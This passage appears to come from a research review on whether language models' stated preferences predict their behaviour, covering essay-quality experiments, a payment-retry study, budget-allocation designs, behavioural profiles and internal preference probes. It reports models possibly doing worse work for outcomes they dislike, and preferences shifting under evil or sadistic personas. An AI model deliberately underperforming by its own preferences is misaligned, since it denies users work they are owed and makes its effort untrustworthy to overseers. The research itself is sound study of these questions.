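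In the first two controls, success always funded health care at a children's hospital, and only the instruction changed. Telling models to try harder improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations, and calling them "world-class" improved it in 10. In the third control, success would fund something harmful. Even after Zhou and Ackerman excluded refusals, the remaining texts were worse than those written when the prompt named no outcome.

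Instructions to try harder also changed features of the text that don't depend on a judge's overall impression. Postmortems grew by 66 words on average and essays by 17, and all three kinds of original writing used rarer words. Part of the 76.8% may therefore reflect the judges' preference for longer texts. But after controlling for length, a separate model asked about specific qualities also found deeper arguments in the essays and more fluent translations. High-ranked outcomes had almost no effect on any of these features. The only weak effect that might be worth pursuing was in grant abstracts, which were 4.7 words longer for high-ranked outcomes, compared with 14.4 words longer under the instruction to try harder. The 4.7-word difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

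Zhou and Ackerman ran three further checks. Turning reasoning on for the essay task made no difference. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably produce more wins. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with texts written under the plain prompt from the first control. Models could easily beat those plain-prompt texts when told to try harder, so they had room to improve, but a preferred outcome didn't lead them to do so. The plain prompt was a slightly odd baseline because it also promised something good, but a separate comparison with prompts that named no outcome also showed no trend with utility.

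### What the result rules out

The top of the interval, 53.6%, is 3.6 points above an even split. Telling models to try harder moved the figure by 26.8 points, and the "world-class" label moved it by 11.2. The experiment therefore rules out an average effect larger than about an eighth of the instruction's effect, or a third of the label's.

The possible effect is even smaller when ties are counted, because only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs had a winner. If ties were about equally common throughout, a win rate of 53.6% would mean that the high-ranked outcome won 24.7% of all pairs and lost 21.3%. The high-ranked outcome would then have led to the noticeably better text in about three more pairs per hundred than the low-ranked one.

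The average is much more informative than the finding that none of the 28 combinations was positive. Each combination had about 138 comparisons with a winner, and after correction for 28 tests, the preferred side had to win roughly 63% of them for the combination to count as positive. A preferred side with a true win rate of 58% would usually have missed that threshold, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect in one model or on one task.

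It also mostly compared good outcomes with other good outcomes. In the three domains about saving lives, even the items at the bottom of a model's ranking were good, such as saving one Christian or one cockroach. Policies were the exception, as many models put mass deportation or a national abortion ban at the bottom. Zhou and Ackerman centred each set of utilities on its own average, so the fitted numbers can't show which outcomes a model would rather prevent.

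When Zhou and Ackerman divided the pairs into tenths by utility gap, the tenth with the largest gaps had the highest win rate for the preferred side, 57.3%. That excess came entirely from policies, and it seems to reflect worse work for low-ranked policies rather than better work for high-ranked ones. One high figure out of ten is weak evidence, but it matches the result for harmful outcomes and suggests that models may hold back for outcomes they oppose even if they don't try harder for ones they favour.

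Finally, the sponsor and the outcomes were fictional, and a model might doubt that anyone would save 1,000 people as a prize for an essay. Even a model that believed the promise couldn't easily tell whether a better essay would change the result, since it knew nothing about the other entries. The prompts also told it to focus solely on the topic. The result for harmful outcomes shows that models didn't simply ignore the sentence about funding, but it doesn't show that they believed it, because safety training could make a model respond to a mention of something dangerous whether or not the danger is real.

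### Retrying a payment that always fails

An exploratory experiment in an appendix to *Value Leakage* suggests the opposite. Betley and colleagues asked models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient using a payment tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times a model tried before it gave up. Two other tools, for listing addresses and checking the balance, failed half the time.

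They ran each condition 50 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total of 850 runs implies 17 conditions, presumably one for each of 16 named recipients and one in which the model chose the recipient. The named recipients included the charity evaluator GiveWell, the animal charity The Humane League, political campaigns, the Chinese Communist Party and a "Coffee Fund". In separate conversations, each model rated how much it would like a $10 donation to each recipient on a scale from 0 to 100, again 50 times.

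Models tended to make more attempts for recipients with higher average liking. The correlation between average liking and average attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini. Each average is fairly precise because there were hundreds of runs, but each correlation uses only about 15 recipients. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.85 for Opus, and the intervals for the other two just include zero.

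Betley and colleagues excluded refusals so that they would measure persistence rather than willingness to comply. All three models always refused to send money to a "Hamas-linked Charity". GPT-5.5 also refused in 47 of 50 runs for each of two political campaigns, so its averages for those campaigns come from three runs each. Those runs may be unrepresentative because they are the ones in which the model was most willing to help.

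Gemini's highest attempt counts are underestimates, because the researchers stopped every run after 300 turns to save money, which cut off 106 of its 850 runs. When Gemini could choose the recipient, 68% of its runs reached the limit, after about 149 attempts each. Opus also tried hardest when it could choose the recipient. The researchers also tested the chosen recipients directly, so choosing seems to have made these two models more persistent than liking the recipient alone would. For GPT-5.5, free choice ranked only ninth of 15 in persistence.

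How long a model persists may also depend on how cautious it is. In one run, Opus tried three times to pay The Humane League, then reported the problem and asked the user whether to continue, as many users would want. If a model checks with the user sooner when a recipient is controversial, it will make fewer attempts for that recipient even if it works just as hard for all of them. Repeating the experiment with uncontroversial charities that the model likes to different degrees would reduce this problem.

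### Motivation ratings and judged effort

Nahum and colleagues found that a model's ratings of tasks predicted which of two it would choose, and they also tested whether the ratings predicted effort. Five models did each of 1,305 tasks, and GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including "effort and engagement". Ratings made before the task correlated at 0.31 with judged effort and 0.18 with length. Ratings made afterward correlated more strongly, at 0.44 and 0.30, but by then the model could see its answer and may have been rating that rather than the task.

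With a correlation of 0.31, the ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in judged effort, and the choice of tasks could explain much of that. One task was to count from one to a billion. Models rated it low, and none could complete it because every answer stopped at 1,000 tokens. Tasks that needed a body, or that a model ought to refuse, raise the same problem. The ratings also partly measured confidence, correlating at 0.78 with how well the model thought it had mastered the task. When a model rates a task low and then does it badly, it may have correctly predicted that it would do badly rather than withheld effort.

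The judge may not have measured effort separately from quality either, because its scores for the two correlated at 0.81. Nahum and colleagues stopped each model as soon as it had chosen a task, so their study can't show whether the models would have worked harder on the tasks they chose.

Their experiments with prefixes avoid most of these problems by keeping the task the same. Prefixes that called the task meaningless or effort pointless reduced judged effort, overall performance and response length. This is weak evidence about preferences, because such a prefix is close to an instruction not to try. The promise of $1,000 is more informative. It had strongly attracted the same models to a task, but its effects on the quality and effort of their work were mixed.

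### Dividing a fixed budget between two tasks

No published study appears to have asked a model to divide a fixed budget of effort, such as a limited number of tool calls, between a preferred cause and a less preferred one. The design is worth trying because it removes an ambiguity in the other tests, where a model that always works as hard as it can has no extra effort to give a preferred cause. With a fixed budget, that model would still have to decide how much to give each cause.

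The model could receive two equally hard sets of puzzles and 20 calls to a tool that gives hints. The researchers would donate to one charity for each puzzle it solved in the first set and to another for each it solved in the second. Across runs, they would swap which charity went with which set and which set came first. A model with no preference between the charities should use an average of ten calls on each charity's puzzles.

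The value of an extra call determines what the split reveals. If every call solves one more puzzle, even a slight preference should send all 20 calls to the favourite. The result would show which charity the model prefers but not by how much. A better design makes later calls less useful. Suppose that the number of puzzles solved rises with the logarithm of the calls, so that each doubling adds the same number. A model that gives the charities weights w₁ and w₂ then does best by choosing the number of calls a for the first charity that maximises

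w₁ ln a + w₂ ln(20 − a),

which gives a / (20 − a) = w₁ / w₂. A split of 12 calls to 8 would mean that the model values the first charity's money 1.5 times as highly. If the split varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 calls, 200 runs will estimate the average to within about 0.4 of a call.

This calculation assumes that models can plan a budget, and *AllocBench* (2026) gives reason to doubt it. Models did well on its task by waiting to see whether a type of item came up again before spending anything on it. When the task was abstract, four models waited more than 70% of the time. When they had the same information but had to spend tool calls, none waited more than 12% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 spent its budget on a type of item the first time it appeared in 4% of cases in the abstract version and 99% in the tool-call version.

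The experiment therefore needs its own positive control. The researchers could replace the charities with points, make one set worth three times as much as the other, and ask the model for the highest total. The best split would be 15 calls to 5. If the model still divides its calls evenly, an even split between charities shows nothing about its preferences.

### Why quality and persistence may differ

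The models Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote better when told to, so a ceiling on quality can't explain why they found no effect of preferences on effort. A ceiling is still a good explanation for null results on benchmarks where nothing raises the score.

Training to be helpful is a more plausible explanation, but not if it simply makes models do their best for everyone, because instructions to try harder would then have had no effect. More likely, training gives models a usual standard for essays, which they adjust when told to try harder but not when a sponsor's prize changes. They have no such standard for how often to retry a failed payment, so preferences could have more influence on that choice.

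Disbelief may contribute, since a wallet with a balance and a list of addresses is more convincing than a sponsor who offers to save lives in return for essays. Researchers could test this by replacing the sponsor's prize with a small, ordinary donation and telling the model how likely a better entry is to win.

Persistence is also easier to change than essay quality. After every error, the model chooses between trying again and stopping, and the studies of menus and advice suggest that preferences affect choices. Because the model faces this choice repeatedly, small effects add up. If it gives up after each failure with probability q, it makes 1/q attempts on average, so lowering q from 25% to 20% raises the average from four attempts to five. A model writing an essay faces no comparable choice about whether to continue, and more than half of any small improvements would be scored as ties.

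Betley and colleagues also included recipients that a model might oppose, whereas most of Zhou and Ackerman's low-ranked outcomes were still good. If models mainly put in less effort for things they dislike, the payment experiment was more likely to show it.

The two studies' results may still differ simply because they tested different models. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable models because of their cost, and Betley and colleagues tested only those. The mixed effects of the $1,000 promise make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because choice and effort diverged there within the same five models. A direct test would swap the tasks between the two groups of models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would write grant abstracts with donations to the bitcoin recipients as the prize, and Zhou and Ackerman's seven models would try to send the payments. If the first three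 wrote no better for recipients they liked, while the other seven made more attempts for theirs, the difference would come from how effort was measured, not from the models.

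## Comparing the stated ranking with behaviour across several tests

Most studies of language models' preferences measure one or two kinds of behaviour, and each uses its own models and list of options, so their results are hard to compare. A behavioural profile avoids this by using the same model and the same items in every test.

### Building the profile

A profile is a table with one row for each item and one column for each test. Published papers use the word slightly differently. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) uses "behavioral profile" for a model's scores on patterns of behaviour, and Hung uses "profile" for scores that all come from questions. Keeping the stated ranking outside the profile is safer because it prevents the same answers from being counted as both the prediction and the result.

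Each trial needs a fresh conversation and the same system prompt, and each test has to give one score per task:

- **Menu:** how often the model picks the task when offered it with one other task.
- **Opt-out:** how often it takes on the task when it could do nothing instead.
- **Swap:** how often it accepts the task in exchange for one already assigned.
- **Effort:** how often judges prefer its ordinary work on the task to its work when told to try its hardest.
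- **Advice:** how often it recommends the task to a teacher over another exercise that would suit the class equally well.

The effort test only compares work on the same task, because judges can't sensibly compare a story with a sorted list. A score of 50% means the instruction made no difference, either because the model was already doing its best or because the work had no room to improve.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) warns that a profile describes a model only if it recurs across items, framings and tasks. It separates traits from response habits by pairing items so that a trait moves the two answers in opposite directions and a habit moves them in the same one. A similar check for menus can ask, on half the trials, which task the model would rather drop. A model with a real preference will then name the other task,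 while one that habitually names option A will still name A.

### Reading an invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | Stated utility | Menu | Opt-out | Swap | Effort | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | 1.5 | 81% | 98% | 58% | 31% | 61% |
| Crossword clues | 0.6 | 62% | 94% | 31% | 38% | 66% |
| Word list | −0.6 | 35% | 88% | 34% | 36% | 43% |
| Temperature conversions | −1.5 | 22% | 90% | 12% | 33% | 30% |

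In the bottom row, the model picks the conversions in only 22% of menus and rarely swaps another task for them, but it accepts them 90% of the time when the alternative is to do nothing. So it prefers other tasks, but it doesn't avoid the conversions. It also doesn't seem to hold back on them, since their effort score of 33% is close to the story's 31%.

Each column can then be compared with the stated ranking by Spearman's rank correlation,

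ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks. The opt-out column reverses only the bottom two tasks, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The menu column gives 1.0, swap and advice give 0.8 each, and effort gives −0.2.

Researchers should also compare the behavioural columns with each other. Opt-out and swap correlate at only 0.4, although each correlates at 0.8 with the stated ranking. If the behavioural columns agreed with each other but not with the ranking, the problem would probably be in the stated-preference questions.

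### Finding the chance level

Researchers can estimate what correlations would arise by chance by shuffling the stated ranks among the tasks and recalculating. Four tasks have only 24 possible orders, and four of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a correlation as high as the one in the opt-out column would arise by chance one time in six. With 20 tasks, only about 5% of shuffles give a correlation above 0.38.

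The shuffle should reorder the stated ranks but keep each task's behavioural results together, because the tests are related. The average of the five correlations can then serve as a single result, which is 0.64 in the invented table. Two of the 24 possible orders of the stated ranks give this average and none gives a higher one, so even the best possible result would occur by chance 8% of the time. The four tasks here illustrate the method, but a study would need many more.

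A ranking could also predict behaviour well by separating coding from repetitive work, without predicting it within either category. In Nahum and colleagues' data, a task's category accounted for 68% of the variation in motivation ratings. Shuffling the ranking only within categories tests whether it predicts anything that category alone does not.

### Predicting new items

A ranking is more useful if it predicts behaviour on tasks that weren't used to fit the prediction. To test this, researchers can leave out one task, fit the relation between stated utility and behaviour on the others, and predict the missing score. They have to remove every trial that involved the missing task. Otherwise, because the four menu shares in the table add up to 200%, anyone who knew three could calculate the fourth without the stated ranking.

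The opt-out column doesn't have this problem. A straight line fitted to its first three tasks, with stated utility as the predictor, predicts that the model will take on the conversions 84% of the time. The observed figure is 90%, which is closer to the 93% average for those three tasks. Using stated utility made the prediction worse, even though the rank correlation is 0.8.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

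A weak correlation may mean that a ranking has little to do with behaviour, or that one of the two measures is noisy. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A reliability of 1 means no random error, and 0 means nothing else. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the stated ranking has a reliability of 0.90 and the effort scores have one of 0.35, the corrected correlation is

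0.30 / √(0.90 × 0.35) = 0.30 / 0.561 = 0.53.

Even a perfect relation would appear as a correlation of only 0.56 with measures like these.

The split-half check for stated rankings also estimates their reliability. If the scores from the two halves correlate at r, the full set has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.21 gives a reliability of 0.35.

The correction also widens the confidence interval. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval around 0.30 runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, and after correction it runs from 0.20 to 0.84. Both versions belong in a report, because the corrected figure estimates how closely the underlying dispositions are related, while the uncorrected 0.30 is the relevant figure for predicting behaviour from these measures.

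Nahum and colleagues had models rate each task twice, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88. Correcting for noise in the ratings raises the correlation between ratings and judged effort only from 0.31 to 0.33. The reliability of the effort scores matters more. If it were 0.5, correcting for noise in both measures would raise the correlation to 0.47.

Repeating the same question reveals only random error. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) presented models with a tax in nine scenarios, asking in one format for the most they would pay and in another for a yes-or-no vote. Claude Haiku's median maximum never exceeded $1,650 a year, yet it always voted yes at $3,000, even though its income was lower in the vote. When it could reason before naming a figure, its answers were 2.8 times as high. Finding errors like these requires asking the question in several formats, as in Hung's generalisability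 analysis.

### Correlations across models

Across models, average ratings can correlate strongly with how often the models take on tasks, even when no model's ranking predicts its own behaviour. Suppose model A rates stories 80 and lists 70, but takes on stories 70% of the time and lists 80%. Model B rates them 60 and 50, and takes them on 50% and 60% of the time. Model C rates them 40 and 30, and takes them on 30% and 40% of the time. The models' average ratings are 75, 55 and 35, and they take on tasks an average of 75%, 55% and 35% of the time, so the correlation across models is perfect. Yet every model more often takes on the task it rated lower.

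The correlation therefore has to be calculated across items within each model and only then averaged over models.

### Fifteen instruments and three games

No published study appears to have run a full profile of tasks. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested something similar for preferences about money, fairness and the environment. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B ten established and five new choice instruments, in which a model chooses between payments to itself, another person or an environmental cause. The models also played three games with a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. In one they paid into a shared fund, in another they paid to avert a possible loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out.

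Abels and colleagues described behaviour in both settings with the same utility function. Apart from a fixed scale, it is

U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y the other player's and E the environmental result. The weight θₐ is the share of concern for money that goes to the other player.

θₐ was about one half for all three models on the instruments, but close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games. To see what the change in θₐ means, suppose a token contributed to the shared fund returns 0.6 tokens to the model and 0.8 to its partner. The model loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8. If only money matters and θₐ is one half, the contribution is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the model should make it. If θₐ is zero, the contribution is worth −0.4, so the model should keep the token.

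The gap might have arisen because the games last several rounds and models plan badly. To test this, Abels and colleagues used the preferences fitted to the instruments to predict choices in the final round, which requires no planning for later rounds. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The prediction failed most clearly for Muse and Qwen in the shared-fund game, where they kept much more and gave much less than predicted. In the other games, looking after oneself can also prevent a shared loss or save the resource, so errors in the fitted preference weights affected predictions about the partner less.

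Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and errors together to tell them apart. Their choice rule is a conditional logit with a fitted scale and a lapse rate for random choices. For the games, they added terms for discounting later rounds, looking only one round ahead and repeating the previous action. They ran 100 scenarios per game ten times each. A model's preferences and the payoffs are the same in every run of a scenario, so variation in its choices indicates noise. This joint fit predicted choices in new scenarios better than assuming near-perfect play.

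The paper concedes that these tests can't fully separate the possible explanations, because a low contribution can come from selfishness or from short-sighted planning. But random error doesn't explain well why Muse's and Qwen's contributions moved towards zero in the final rounds of the shared-fund game, since it would have spread them out instead.

Abels and colleagues suggest that isolated decisions may reveal different preferences from strategic ones. The wording may matter too, because the instruments mention a passive recipient and a named environmental cause, whereas the games have an active partner and abstract environmental units. The study used only one description of each game. It also compares one set of choices with another, so it doesn't test bare statements of preference.

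Preferences fitted in one game helped predict choices in the others. The agents in this test had personas, such as one told to care only about the environment, and kept the same instructions in every game, so some of the transfer may come from the instructions. Across personas, the weights fitted to the instruments correlated at 0.83 with the instructed weights, even though the instruments had failed to predict how the same models played without instructions. Differences between personas, like differences between models, can make a measure look better than it is.

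In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) also found less consistency outside simple choices. When language models could freely divide a sum of money, most offered close to half, whatever the size of the sum, and a standard economic model of inequality aversion fitted their choices well. In a simulated job search, where the language models accepted or rejected successive offers, an economic model fitted their choices less well and their preferences were more fragile.

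Even in the simple game, results depended on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% of the sum when it advised the player, but offered about 44% when it was the player. The advice and menu columns of a profile could differ for the same reason.

### When self-reports predict behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. The models first answered questions about the specific behaviour, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully, and then did the task in either the same conversation or a separate one. The table gives the average within-model correlations between behaviour and either the stated intention or the self-report that in theory best fitted the task.

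| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On the sycophancy test, the models' self-reports were fairly consistent between the two arrangements, correlating at 0.59, but their behaviour was not, at −0.02. The questionnaire had changed the behaviour that followed it. Behaviour on the bias test was almost perfectly consistent (0.98), but models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, because people who try to suppress bias can show the same reversal, but anyone who took the self-reports at face value would have predicted the opposite.

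The paper concludes that self-reports reach human levels of accuracy within a conversation, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding implicit bias. Including it lowers the average to 0.25. Across separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

How well people's self-reports predict their behaviour depends on how specific the question is. *Your LLM, Your Style* cites correlations of roughly 0 to 0.20 between people's self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait, while Kocielnik and colleagues cite 0.47 for intentions about a specific act. In the models Kocielnik and colleagues tested, answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing about behaviour, even in the same conversation. A stated ranking of particular tasks is closer to a question about a specific act, so it should be more likely to predict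 behaviour.

Their correlations also measure something slightly different from a profile's. Each one covers about 54 runs of the same task under different settings and prompts. It tests whether a model acts on an intention more in the runs where it reports a stronger one, not whether it chooses or works harder on the tasks it ranks higher.

Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent across conversations in 75% of cases, but it did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it. Mahajan and colleagues tried putting a model's own stated ranking of values into its system prompt, but its choices in dilemmas often matched the ranking less well afterwards.

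### An internal signal behind choices

If one internal signal guides a model's choices, reading it could show whether different tests measure the same preference. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B by training a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict each task's fitted utility. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe trained on a separate model's representation of the text did worse, so the content of the tasks probably doesn't fully explain the results.

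To test whether the signal drives choices, they added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. The share of answers choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99% as they moved from strongly suppressing its signal to strongly amplifying it. A random change of the same size had no effect. Their methods produced no comparable swing on Qwen. This is good causal evidence that the signal drives choices in one model. Reading the same probe while the model answers survey questions would help show whether its stated preferences use the signal too.

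Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones under the ordinary assistant persona, but 1.15 points above them when the prompt described an evil character. The probe trained on the assistant's choices also predicted the evil character's choices, but with a correlation of only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. In a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic, the assistant-trained probe had essentially no predictive power. Researchers should therefore measure a model's preferences again when the system prompt changes its character.

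### What each pattern allows researchers to infer

Researchers can use the stated ranking to forecast behaviour on similar tasks under the same persona if it agrees with the results of every test, both within and between categories, and also predicts behaviour on new tasks. They still need to check whether the tasks' difficulty or length explains the agreement.

If the stated ranking came from pairwise questions and matches only the menu and advice columns, which also offer pairs, it supports a forecast only of pairwise answers. Researchers shouldn't average the columns, because the average can look stable even when the columns conflict. In Hung's study, the averaged profiles of the five models with complete data correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.95, although the formats being averaged often disagreed.

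Whether a stated ranking matches behaviour can also depend on the kind of behaviour tested. In the invented table, the ranking agrees with the model's choices but not with its effort, much like the results of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Researchers could use such a ranking to predict which task a model will take, but not how well it will do the task.

When no column agrees with the ranking, the next step is to check the reliability of the behavioural scores and the positive controls. If the scores are mostly noise, or the controls had no effect, the profile is no reason to reject the ranking. If the scores are reliable and the controls worked, the ranking predicts these behaviours poorly. The columns may still agree with each other, as the games did in the study by Abels and colleagues. In that case the model has stable behavioural tendencies that the stated-preference questions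 did not capture, and one behavioural test will predict another better than the stated ranking does.
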